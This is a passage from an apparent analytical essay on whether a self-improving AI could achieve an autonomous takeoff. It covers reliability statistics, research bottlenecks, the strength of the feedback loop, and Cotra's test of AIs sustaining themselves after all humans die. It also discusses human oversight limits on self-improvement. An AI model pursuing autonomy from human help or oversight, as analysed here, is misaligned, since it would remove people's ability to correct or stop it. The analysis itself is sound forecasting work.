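Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If κ is 1, the risk is constant. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models of the time and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction. It makes a great difference to long tasks, as the formula shows for three values of κ:

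| Length of task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times *T* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A forecaster who assumes a constant risk will therefore be much too pessimistic about long chains of work and somewhat too optimistic about short ones. But METR, which collected the data, uses a different curve that fits about equally well. Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability. The data provide very little evidence about the range that matters most here. An AI needs about 99.9% reliability on each obstacle to get past 100 of them nine times in ten, and Hamilton thinks that telling the curves apart at such extremes could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks or more.

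### One cause behind many obstacles

The AI's failures on different obstacles may also be correlated. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 5%, perhaps because the AI either has a certain blind spot or does not. The average *p* is 2.5%, and putting that into the survival formula for 100 obstacles gives 8%. The right answer is about 50%, because the AI always succeeds if *p* is 0 and almost never does if *p* is 5%.

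Shared causes also make early success more informative. If this AI gets past the first 50 obstacles, the chance that it has no blind spot rises from 50% to 93%, and so does its chance of getting past the next 50. Most of the danger comes early, so people standing by to help would have little to do after the first 50 obstacles. This assumes that later obstacles resemble the earlier ones, but an AI could solve 50 software problems and still have a blind spot for hardware.

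The falling risk of failure in Hamilton's result might mean that agents recover from mistakes or learn as they work, in which case persistence helps them overcome obstacles. But Ord had pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant, because an agent that has lasted a long time is probably on an easy one. If that is the explanation, the agent might do no better on the next hard task.

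### Several routes round an obstacle

If a training method fails, an AI can try another method, a smaller model, or different data. An obstacle stops progress only if every route around it fails. Suppose the AI faces 100 obstacles and each route fails 40% of the time. With one route per obstacle, the AI has practically no chance of getting past all 100. With five independent routes per obstacle, all five fail about 1% of the time, so the chance rises to roughly 37%. With ten independent routes, it is 99%.

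But routes often fail together. If one obstacle in a hundred closes every route, as a power cut would, *p* can't fall below 1%, and the chance of success can't exceed 37% no matter how many routes the AI finds.

Yudkowsky told Chollet that smart agents look for ways round bottlenecks. His earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) goes further and argues that unknown factors should generally raise our estimate of what such an agent can achieve, because the agent will look for the helpful ones and leave the harmful ones alone.

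That works when the agent can choose which opportunities to pursue. Suppose ten unexplored lines of research have results that vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of one month's progress. An AI that can try all ten and keep the best should expect to gain about a month and a half. But if the next model needs all ten to work, the AI can't discard the worst one. Nor can it avoid an unknown fault in its only available power supply. Yudkowsky also saw a problem with relying on unknown benefits, because an argument that nothing could defeat is insensitive to the facts. He stressed that the case for an intelligence explosion was meant to stand without that argument.

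### Delay instead of defeat

Many real obstacles would make the AI wait for a person rather than defeat it, a possibility the estimate has left out so far. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must be done in order, and each takes a person 8 hours, for a total of 800 hours. An AI does 95 of the steps 100 times faster, and the other 5 still need a person. The AI's steps take 7.6 hours and the person's take 40, so the project takes 47.6 hours, about 17 times faster than before. Even if the AI did its steps instantly, the 40 hours of human work would remain, so the project could be at most 20 times faster.

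In general, if people must do a fraction *h* of the work and the AI does the rest *s* times faster, the gain is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Making the AI ten times faster again would shorten the project only from 47.6 hours to 40.8. Reducing the human steps from five to one would shorten it to 15.9 hours, an overall speedup of about 50 times. If each of the five human steps instead took a full day because the engineer was asleep or busy, the project would take 127.6 hours, and the overall speedup would be only about six times.

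This AI has no chance of an autonomous takeoff, since it needs a person five times in every project, yet research still goes many times faster than it did with people alone. So a probability for version (c) means little unless the forecaster says whether it is for an autonomous takeoff or for a takeoff of any kind. Every obstacle that needs a person counts against autonomy, but it counts against the takeoff itself only if nobody removes it or if the wait is so long that the takeoff is no longer fast.

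The time needed to build each new AI model sets another limit. In Burtsev's model, faster research eventually stops helping, because an improvement can't contribute to further improvements until it is in a working successor. At best, its effect multiplies by the ratio χ*a*/σ once per cycle. If the ratio is 1.5, the effect grows by a factor of about 5 a year with a three-month cycle, or 2.25 if human checks stretch the cycle to six months.

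### Choosing a reference class

The obvious way to estimate *N* and *p* is to look at similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. This is called taking the outside view. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping much more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip. The outside view is appealing for unforeseen obstacles because forecasters can count how many came up in past cases without knowing what the next ones will be.

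It is much less clear which cases are similar. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes one critic who classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have allegedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week to every month. The essay calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Hanson's class at least contains events rather than just beliefs about them, but it has only four members and describes growth rates, not obstacles.

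Yudkowsky adds a deeper objection, borrowed from the economist Robert Lucas, that a regularity may hold only while the conditions behind it stay the same. Chips improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them, but that is poor evidence of how fast they would improve if the engineers themselves ran on ever faster chips. Records of human engineers rescuing AI projects have the same weakness. Today's projects rely on engineers partly because engineers are available, and a project without any might build in more spare parts and automatic restarts. It might also move into unfamiliar territory so fast that it ran into more unforeseen problems.

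The closest class is probably the run of unexpected problems in recent AI development, and the record needs to show who removed each one. Suppose an AI has got past 100 of these without help. Laplace's rule, the one that estimates a coin's bias from past flips, puts the chance that the next problem defeats it at 1 in 102. For the next 100 problems, each success raises the estimate for the one after it, so the chance of passing them all is

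101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201 = 101/201,

or about 50%. Fixing *p* at 1 in 102 would give only 37%, because it leaves out the possibility that the true risk is much lower. A clean record of any length supports roughly even odds of an equally long clean run to follow. For 90% confidence about the next 100 problems, the AI would need a clean record of about 900. All this assumes that the new problems are drawn from the same mix as the old ones, and an AI that was changing itself quickly would soon strain that assumption.

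Yudkowsky applies the same rule to takeoffs. AI research has repeatedly reached new combinations of intelligence and computing power, and as of 2013 none had set off an intelligence explosion. If there had been 60 such advances, the rule would give the next one a less than 2% chance of setting one off, but about even odds that at least one of the next 60 would. So a long run of failures doesn't rule out eventual success, whether with takeoffs or with obstacles.

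### Two opposite errors

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames three habits for results like this: people forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, they overlook alternative routes, and they avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%. Someone with these habits can make any event look impossible by listing enough stages.

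The first habit is especially tempting with unknown obstacles. An AI that has already overcome 90 surprises probably doesn't fail at one in ten, and a forecaster has to take those 90 successes into account when estimating its chance of overcoming the 91st. The third habit is easy to test for. If someone names ten obstacles and gives the AI an 80% chance of overcoming each, its overall chance is 11%. If they then split every obstacle into two parts and give each part 80%, the total falls to about 1%, although nothing about the AI has changed. They should have given each part about 89% to keep the total the same.

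Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman replied that its probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that the alternative routes were much less likely. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. This seems fair, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and one surprising election can't refute it. But the critics have shown that the method is hard to use well with thirty guesses in a row.

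The opposite error is to ignore obstacles that nobody has identified. *Fault Trees* reports an experiment in which people judged diagrams of why a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as an insufficient battery charge or a defective fuel system, and one branch for all other problems. If a diagram leaves out the ignition, the probability given to the last branch should rise to include it. But people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". A forecaster makes the same mistake by finding an answer to each known obstacle to self-improvement and concluding that no obstacles remain.

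One remedy is to add a separate term for unlisted obstacles and base its size on past projects. Suppose that in earlier projects, the risks people listed beforehand included 60% of the serious problems that later arose. Forecasters who list 12 obstacles for the next project would then expect about 8 more that nobody has thought of. These 8 alone reduce the chance of success to 92% if each has a 1% chance of causing failure, and to 43% if each has a 10% chance.

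Kruel argues that an estimate should also include doubt about the methods behind it, since the whole calculation may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster calculates a 1% chance of an autonomous takeoff, but thinks there is a one in five chance that the model is worthless, and would say 50% without it. The combined estimate is about 11%. A calculated 99% would fall to about 89%. Even moderate doubt about the model therefore rules out estimates as extreme as 1% or 99%. More arithmetic won't remove that doubt, though a record of which surprises agents meet and who deals with them might.

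## Sorting obstacles in AI research by what would remove them

An AI that gets stuck while building its successor may need a new idea, the result of a long experiment, more computing power, more data, or someone's judgement. It can most easily add its own labour, by running more or faster copies of itself. Extra labour helps much more with some of these needs than with others.

| What is missing | Example from model development | What more AI labour does |
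|---|---|---|
| A new idea | A better basic design for language models | Removes the obstacle if the idea is within the AI's reach |
| A long experiment | A full-scale training run to check that a promising change still helps | Speeds up the preparation and analysis, but not the run itself |
| Computing power | Chips on which to test thousands of ideas | Gets more out of the existing chips, but supplies no new ones |
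| New data | Records of how security experts attack a model | Removes the obstacle if a program can check the answers, and otherwise mostly speeds up collection |
| Human judgement | A decision on whether a higher-scoring model is really more useful | Removes the obstacle if the AI judges well enough, but does nothing if people keep the decision |

### Ideas that get harder to find

Today's language models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that replaced an older one, the LSTM. That advance required a new idea, and a larger number of AI researchers should find the next such idea sooner. How much sooner depends on how many good ideas are still easy to find.

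Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell 18-fold, so the industry needed far more labour and money to maintain that pace. Thorstad grants that AIs would be good at handling a large stock of knowledge, which is one thing that slows human researchers down, but the easy discoveries would still run out if AIs did the research.

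This matters most for forecasts in which AI improves by many orders of magnitude. If each round of improvement takes 10% more work than the last, the 50th round takes over 100 times as much work as the first. Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity by 2026. Thorstad notes that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. That comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, when hardly anyone had looked for ideas in the field.

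The chip industry also provides the best reply to Thorstad. Ideas became 18 times harder to find, but progress continued for four decades because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. People had to supply that effort, whereas a self-improving AI could supply its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort also grew quickly over that period, so this doesn't refute Thorstad, but it does mean that the argument depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

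AI agents may also use up the easy ideas themselves. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and try to explain the common impression that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If that impression is right, a new generation of agents could bring a burst of progress that fades once the easy improvements run out. People would then be useful if they could find improvements that the agents can't.

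### Long experiments and scarce chips

Researchers can't always judge an idea from small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the computing power needed by the transformer and the LSTM. The transformer needed about 6 times less at 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times less at 10¹⁷, and an estimated 91 times less at the scale at which its inventors introduced it. A test at only the smallest scale would have shown a small part of the benefit. An AI could plan the larger test in seconds but would still have to wait for the result.

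Sceptics also conclude from this that if software improved very fast while the supply of chips hardly grew, ideas that pay off only at larger scales would be worth less than they were in the past, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with three times as many in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms look slightly more than three times as efficient. Tested at the 2025 scale, they would be 2.5 times as efficient. The correction is modest because computing power grew only threefold between the two measurements, and it would be much larger if companies compared algorithms across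 a thousandfold increase. Davidson is guessing how companies make these comparisons, and asks them to publish the data.

Experiments use far more computing power than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final runs, and the rest into experiments. So a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips would have many ideas it could not test.

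How much a shortage of computing power would hold back a self-improving AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power initially contribute equally, and labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1, research output grows about 32-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it roughly doubles, and even infinite labour would not take it further. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. So nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise research output a lot or very little without more chips.

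Recent evidence about Anthropic suggests that both better algorithms and more computing power matter to AI progress. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. Our World in Data estimates about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better algorithms can apparently replace a good deal of training, although the strongest Claude models may be among those that took more than 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it is consistent with that view. Josh You,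 in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI can produce its own training data when a program can check the answers. For example, it can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep the solutions that pass. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, presents the dispute over tasks whose answers a program can't check.

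Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Reed told Transformer that AI research consists of skills people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and talked through the job, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Reed expects delays like these to add several years to the takeoff.

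Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. One set trains models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The company needs people who are very good at such attacks to design the tasks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of examples of experts at work in every field. A model that understands messy real situations poorly also can't generate good data about them, and without that data it won't come to understand them.

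Davidson replies that a better learner would need much less data, as people show. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more. An AI that automated its own research could look for a learning method as efficient as ours and practise it on tasks with checkable answers. If the method worked in law, drug discovery and computer games, it would probably work elsewhere, and a little human data would be enough to confirm this. Davidson also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

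Davidson's reply is plausible about what AI could eventually do, since the human brain proves that efficient learning is possible. It is weaker on timing, because the better learning method is itself a new idea that the AI would have to find, and Reed doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at finding new paradigms. Until somebody finds it, people have a real role as the source of the missing data, which supports the supply version of the objection. However, the two sides disagree mainly about whether the delay would last months or many years, and a delay would slow the takeoff rather than stop it.

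### Judging many things at once

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) names three conditions for recursive self-improvement to lead to an explosion: the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; each gain must be larger than the last; and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects friction to undermine all three conditions. As developers add agents and computing power, Lambert expects more of the work to be lost or repeated, and progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

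Much of this friction comes from work that requires judgement. Agents are already good at lowering a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers are good at getting many ideas to work together, and an agent that excels at improving one number may lack this skill.

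One good reply is that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Another good reply is that the loop does not need good judgement about everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, so an AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms while still writing mediocre prose.

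Anyone who gives this second reply accepts much of Lambert's argument, since an AI with only narrow abilities may run out of things to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" would end. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. And if AI improves one part of training a hundredfold while another part stays the same, the second part soon accounts for nearly all the cost, as the human steps did in the 100-step project. AI will probably make the largest improvements to the parts where success is easy to check.

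Sometimes people keep a decision for themselves even though the AI could make it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits on measures such as loss, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some milestone. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and is eager to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using loss. More AI labour can't remove such a limit and could only speed up the safety research that would let people lift it.

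### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues put these obstacles into an economic model. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement, which people define in too many ways, and ask when AI progress would show a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This doesn't require the AI to be autonomous. A laboratory with 500 human researchers could have a self-sustaining acceleration, provided it didn't need to hire more. An AI that did all the research alone, however, might progress more and more slowly if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than its ability to find them.

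The simplest version of the model has only researchers and algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If algorithms that are 1% better let the same researchers make discoveries more than 1% faster, the elasticity is above 1 and progress accelerates without further help. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, which quantifies Thorstad's point.

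The next version adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI produces better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If chips, data or human researchers become scarce, an increase in AI ability adds less to research, and the loop may no longer sustain itself. In the last version, more capable AI also earns money that buys more chips and data, which would ease the shortages but take longer.

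For the loop that runs through AI ability, the condition comes to

(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI ability) × (AI ability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The left-hand side corresponds to *k* in the comparison with a chain reaction.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. This logarithmic relationship already accounts for another of Thorstad's objections, that exponential growth in computing power tends to bring only linear gains in performance. The condition then holds if one more point increases research effort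 by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, and *k* is

1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56.

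On these numbers, an initial gain leads to further gains totaling about 1.3 times its size before the effect stops. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

### How much AI speeds up researchers

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated the speed-up in another way in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that the new code is as useful per line as the old, that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In the standard economic model for combining two kinds of work, this makes a researcher

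8^0.5 = 2.83

times as productive. The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. Across a wide range of assumptions it stays between about 2.6 and 3.1.

The same calculation suggests that human work outside coding, the other half of the job, had not yet become a hard limit. If it had, sensible researchers would have written at most twice as much code, because any more would have been useless to them, but their code output increased eightfold.

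The assumption about code quality is the most doubtful. The estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose (a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment) and speeds up routine code more than critical code. People may also write barely useful code because writing it has become easy and fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

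A faster researcher still has to share the chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which overall progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55, so 2.83 times as much labour yields only 1.77 times as much progress. This overall figure is the more suitable one for the condition above, which concerns all research effort and not just the human part. The return to research is uncertain too, since some estimates have algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows how *k* changes, if research effort triples each year in every case:

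| Research speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | *k* if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | *k* if they improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 times (Kwa's overall figure) | 3.6% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and it may be too generous. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would lower every *k* in the table. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

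The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical still in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam expects very rapid progress but calculates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, slightly below the lowest figure in the table. Naam argues that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the picture.

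Some of that data arrived two months later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported an earlier acceleration, with the best score on Epoch's index growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. These findings make it hard to argue that progress has not accelerated, and they count against Lambert's straight line, though Lambert could fairly answer that a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model.

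But an acceleration can have causes other than AI improving itself. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and companies have been buying computing power rapidly. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a loop can begin to amplify itself before the curve visibly changes. So the best reply to Naam is that the loop may be getting stronger. The 9% per point is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come in the last eight, the rate would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Code output at Anthropic rose steeply towards the end of the period, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a summary of the larger paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham find none of the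 evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Bottlenecks that everyone can see coming

None of these bottlenecks is unforeseen. Researchers have written for years about diminishing returns, scarce chips, slow training runs, missing data and the limits of automatic tests. They don't know how much each one will slow progress, partly because it is still unsettled how easily computing power can substitute for labour. The bottlenecks may be a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, but they give less support to the objection that a self-improving AI couldn't handle unforeseen problems without human help.

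One reason is that forecasters can include a known bottleneck in their estimates, as the model of Cunningham and colleagues does explicitly. Anyone who lowers a forecast because chips are scarce, and then lowers it again for unforeseen obstacles with chips in mind, has counted the same problem twice. The allowance for unforeseen obstacles should cover only those the forecast doesn't already include.

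Another reason is that developers can prepare for shortages they expect. They buy data before they run out of it, reserve chips years ahead, and look for algorithms that need less of both. They can't prepare this way for problems that nobody expects.

Whether people could help also matters. An engineer can't make a training run finish sooner, and once an AI has matched human researchers, they would find the remaining ideas at least as hard to discover as it would. But people may have the data or judgement that the AI lacks. Shortages of data and judgement therefore support the supply version of the objection, even though they are well known. They don't support the rescue version, which requires an unexpected problem.

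When something goes wrong unexpectedly, the AI first has to work out what kind of obstacle it faces. If a new model stops improving halfway through training, the cause could be a bad idea, poor data, too little computing power or a mistake in the code. More chips won't help if the code is wrong. Evidence about diagnosis is therefore more relevant to the rescue version than any estimate of *k*. Cunningham and colleagues report tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from earlier in 2026, in which AI generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours per problem, but had low pass rates on complex debugging problems. An agent with that profile would make fast progress until something broke, though benchmark problems differ from real training failures and newer models are more capable.

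## When the missing thing is physical: chips, factories and human hands

An agent may correctly trace a stalled training run to a burnt-out power supply and still be unable to replace it. A technician has to install a spare, and a factory has to make that spare. The supply version of the objection is strongest in cases like this, because a better diagnosis doesn't help an AI that can't get the part or install it.

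### If everyone died tomorrow

In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for whether AI is self-sufficient. AIs would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Just to survive, the AIs would need robots to maintain and eventually replace the power infrastructure and the buildings that house the chips. The AIs could grow at first by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build new data centres and power plants. Over the years they would also face scarce materials, their own pollution and occasional geomagnetic storms, so passing the test would involve dealing with many unforeseen problems.

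An AI could have the necessary skills and still fail the test. If people had run the power stations until the day they died, an AI that knew how to run one might not be able to build the robots it needed in time. Cotra is happy for the test to work this way, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

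Machines can be extremely useful long before they can work without people. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of farming. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines still need people to run them. Cotra calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they can produce anything there without people, however slowly. She expects AI to become adequate at AI research within a couple of years, and at producing AI hardware and electricity only later.

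### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably will by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They explained their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk.

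Lee's main evidence is that robots that work well still spread slowly. Six years before the interview, Lee visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars work but will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee thinks humanoid robots are harder because a human hand is full of touch sensors and a human body can work for decades. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or a billion robots to work.

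Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly, and she says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. If companies built 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the total would reach 100 million in about 13 years, or in nine if output tripled every year. To meet Cotra's date, output would therefore have to grow very fast, or the AI population would have to manage with fewer robots. The robots would also have to last. If each one wore out after a week and nobody could repair it, a factory making 10,000 a year would keep fewer than 200 working at a time.

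Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoids built, and would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to estimate how many people the current AI population depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions, and to track that number as it shrinks. Lee regards humanoids as the early warning sign. Lee thinks people will remain essential, however impressive the robots are, if companies instead build better specialised robots that each need a person nearby to do the last 1–5% of the job. Large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would change Lee's mind, even if their hands were poor.

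### A worn part in a chip factory

One repair illustrates what that last 1–5% consists of. Suppose a part wears out in an etching machine, which carves circuits into silicon wafers, and the wafers start coming out faulty.

Robots are already good at noticing that something is wrong. *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (최, 2026) reports that two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have patrolled the floor beneath the production area at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant since April 2026. By November they had walked about 900 km and made over 90,000 inspections, with a 99% success rate on their missions. But the robots only read gauges and take temperatures, and a person does the repair. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* describes the benefit of such patrols as more "wrench time" for maintenance crews, who spend less time looking for problems.

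Next, somebody has to find the cause, and AI can help here too. ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it gives its field engineers AI for machine diagnostics. But much of the relevant knowledge isn't in any manual. Chip makers still rely heavily on operators' experience, and each equipment manufacturer has its own maintenance procedures and data systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops one particular machine from malfunctioning.

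Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both seem plausible, but they take time on real machines. An AI that learned to repair an etching machine by trial and error would ruin some wafers and perhaps a machine or two.

The AI may also need a replacement part. If a spare is in stock, someone only has to fetch it. If not, the AI has to order one from a supplier that has suppliers of its own. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and only one of them, the German company Carl Zeiss, can supply the optics for its most advanced machines. ASML also reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factory, so an AI without people would need repair workshops as well as factories.

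Robots are weakest at fitting the part. In the newest factories, specialised machines move the wafers and people are barely present during normal production, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. STMicroelectronics plans to use 100 or more humanoids for similar routine work in older plants. But in maintenance, the trade association SEMI found that over 97% of the logistics for components were not designed with robots in mind, according to Shim in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, sells a mobile robotic arm called Dextro that can clean the inside of a machine, replace worn parts and remove stuck wafers, according to *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*. A technician or engineer still operates it, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Lam Research Introduces the Semiconductor Industry's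 First Collaborative Robot*. After the repair, somebody also has to calibrate the machine and check that it makes good wafers again.

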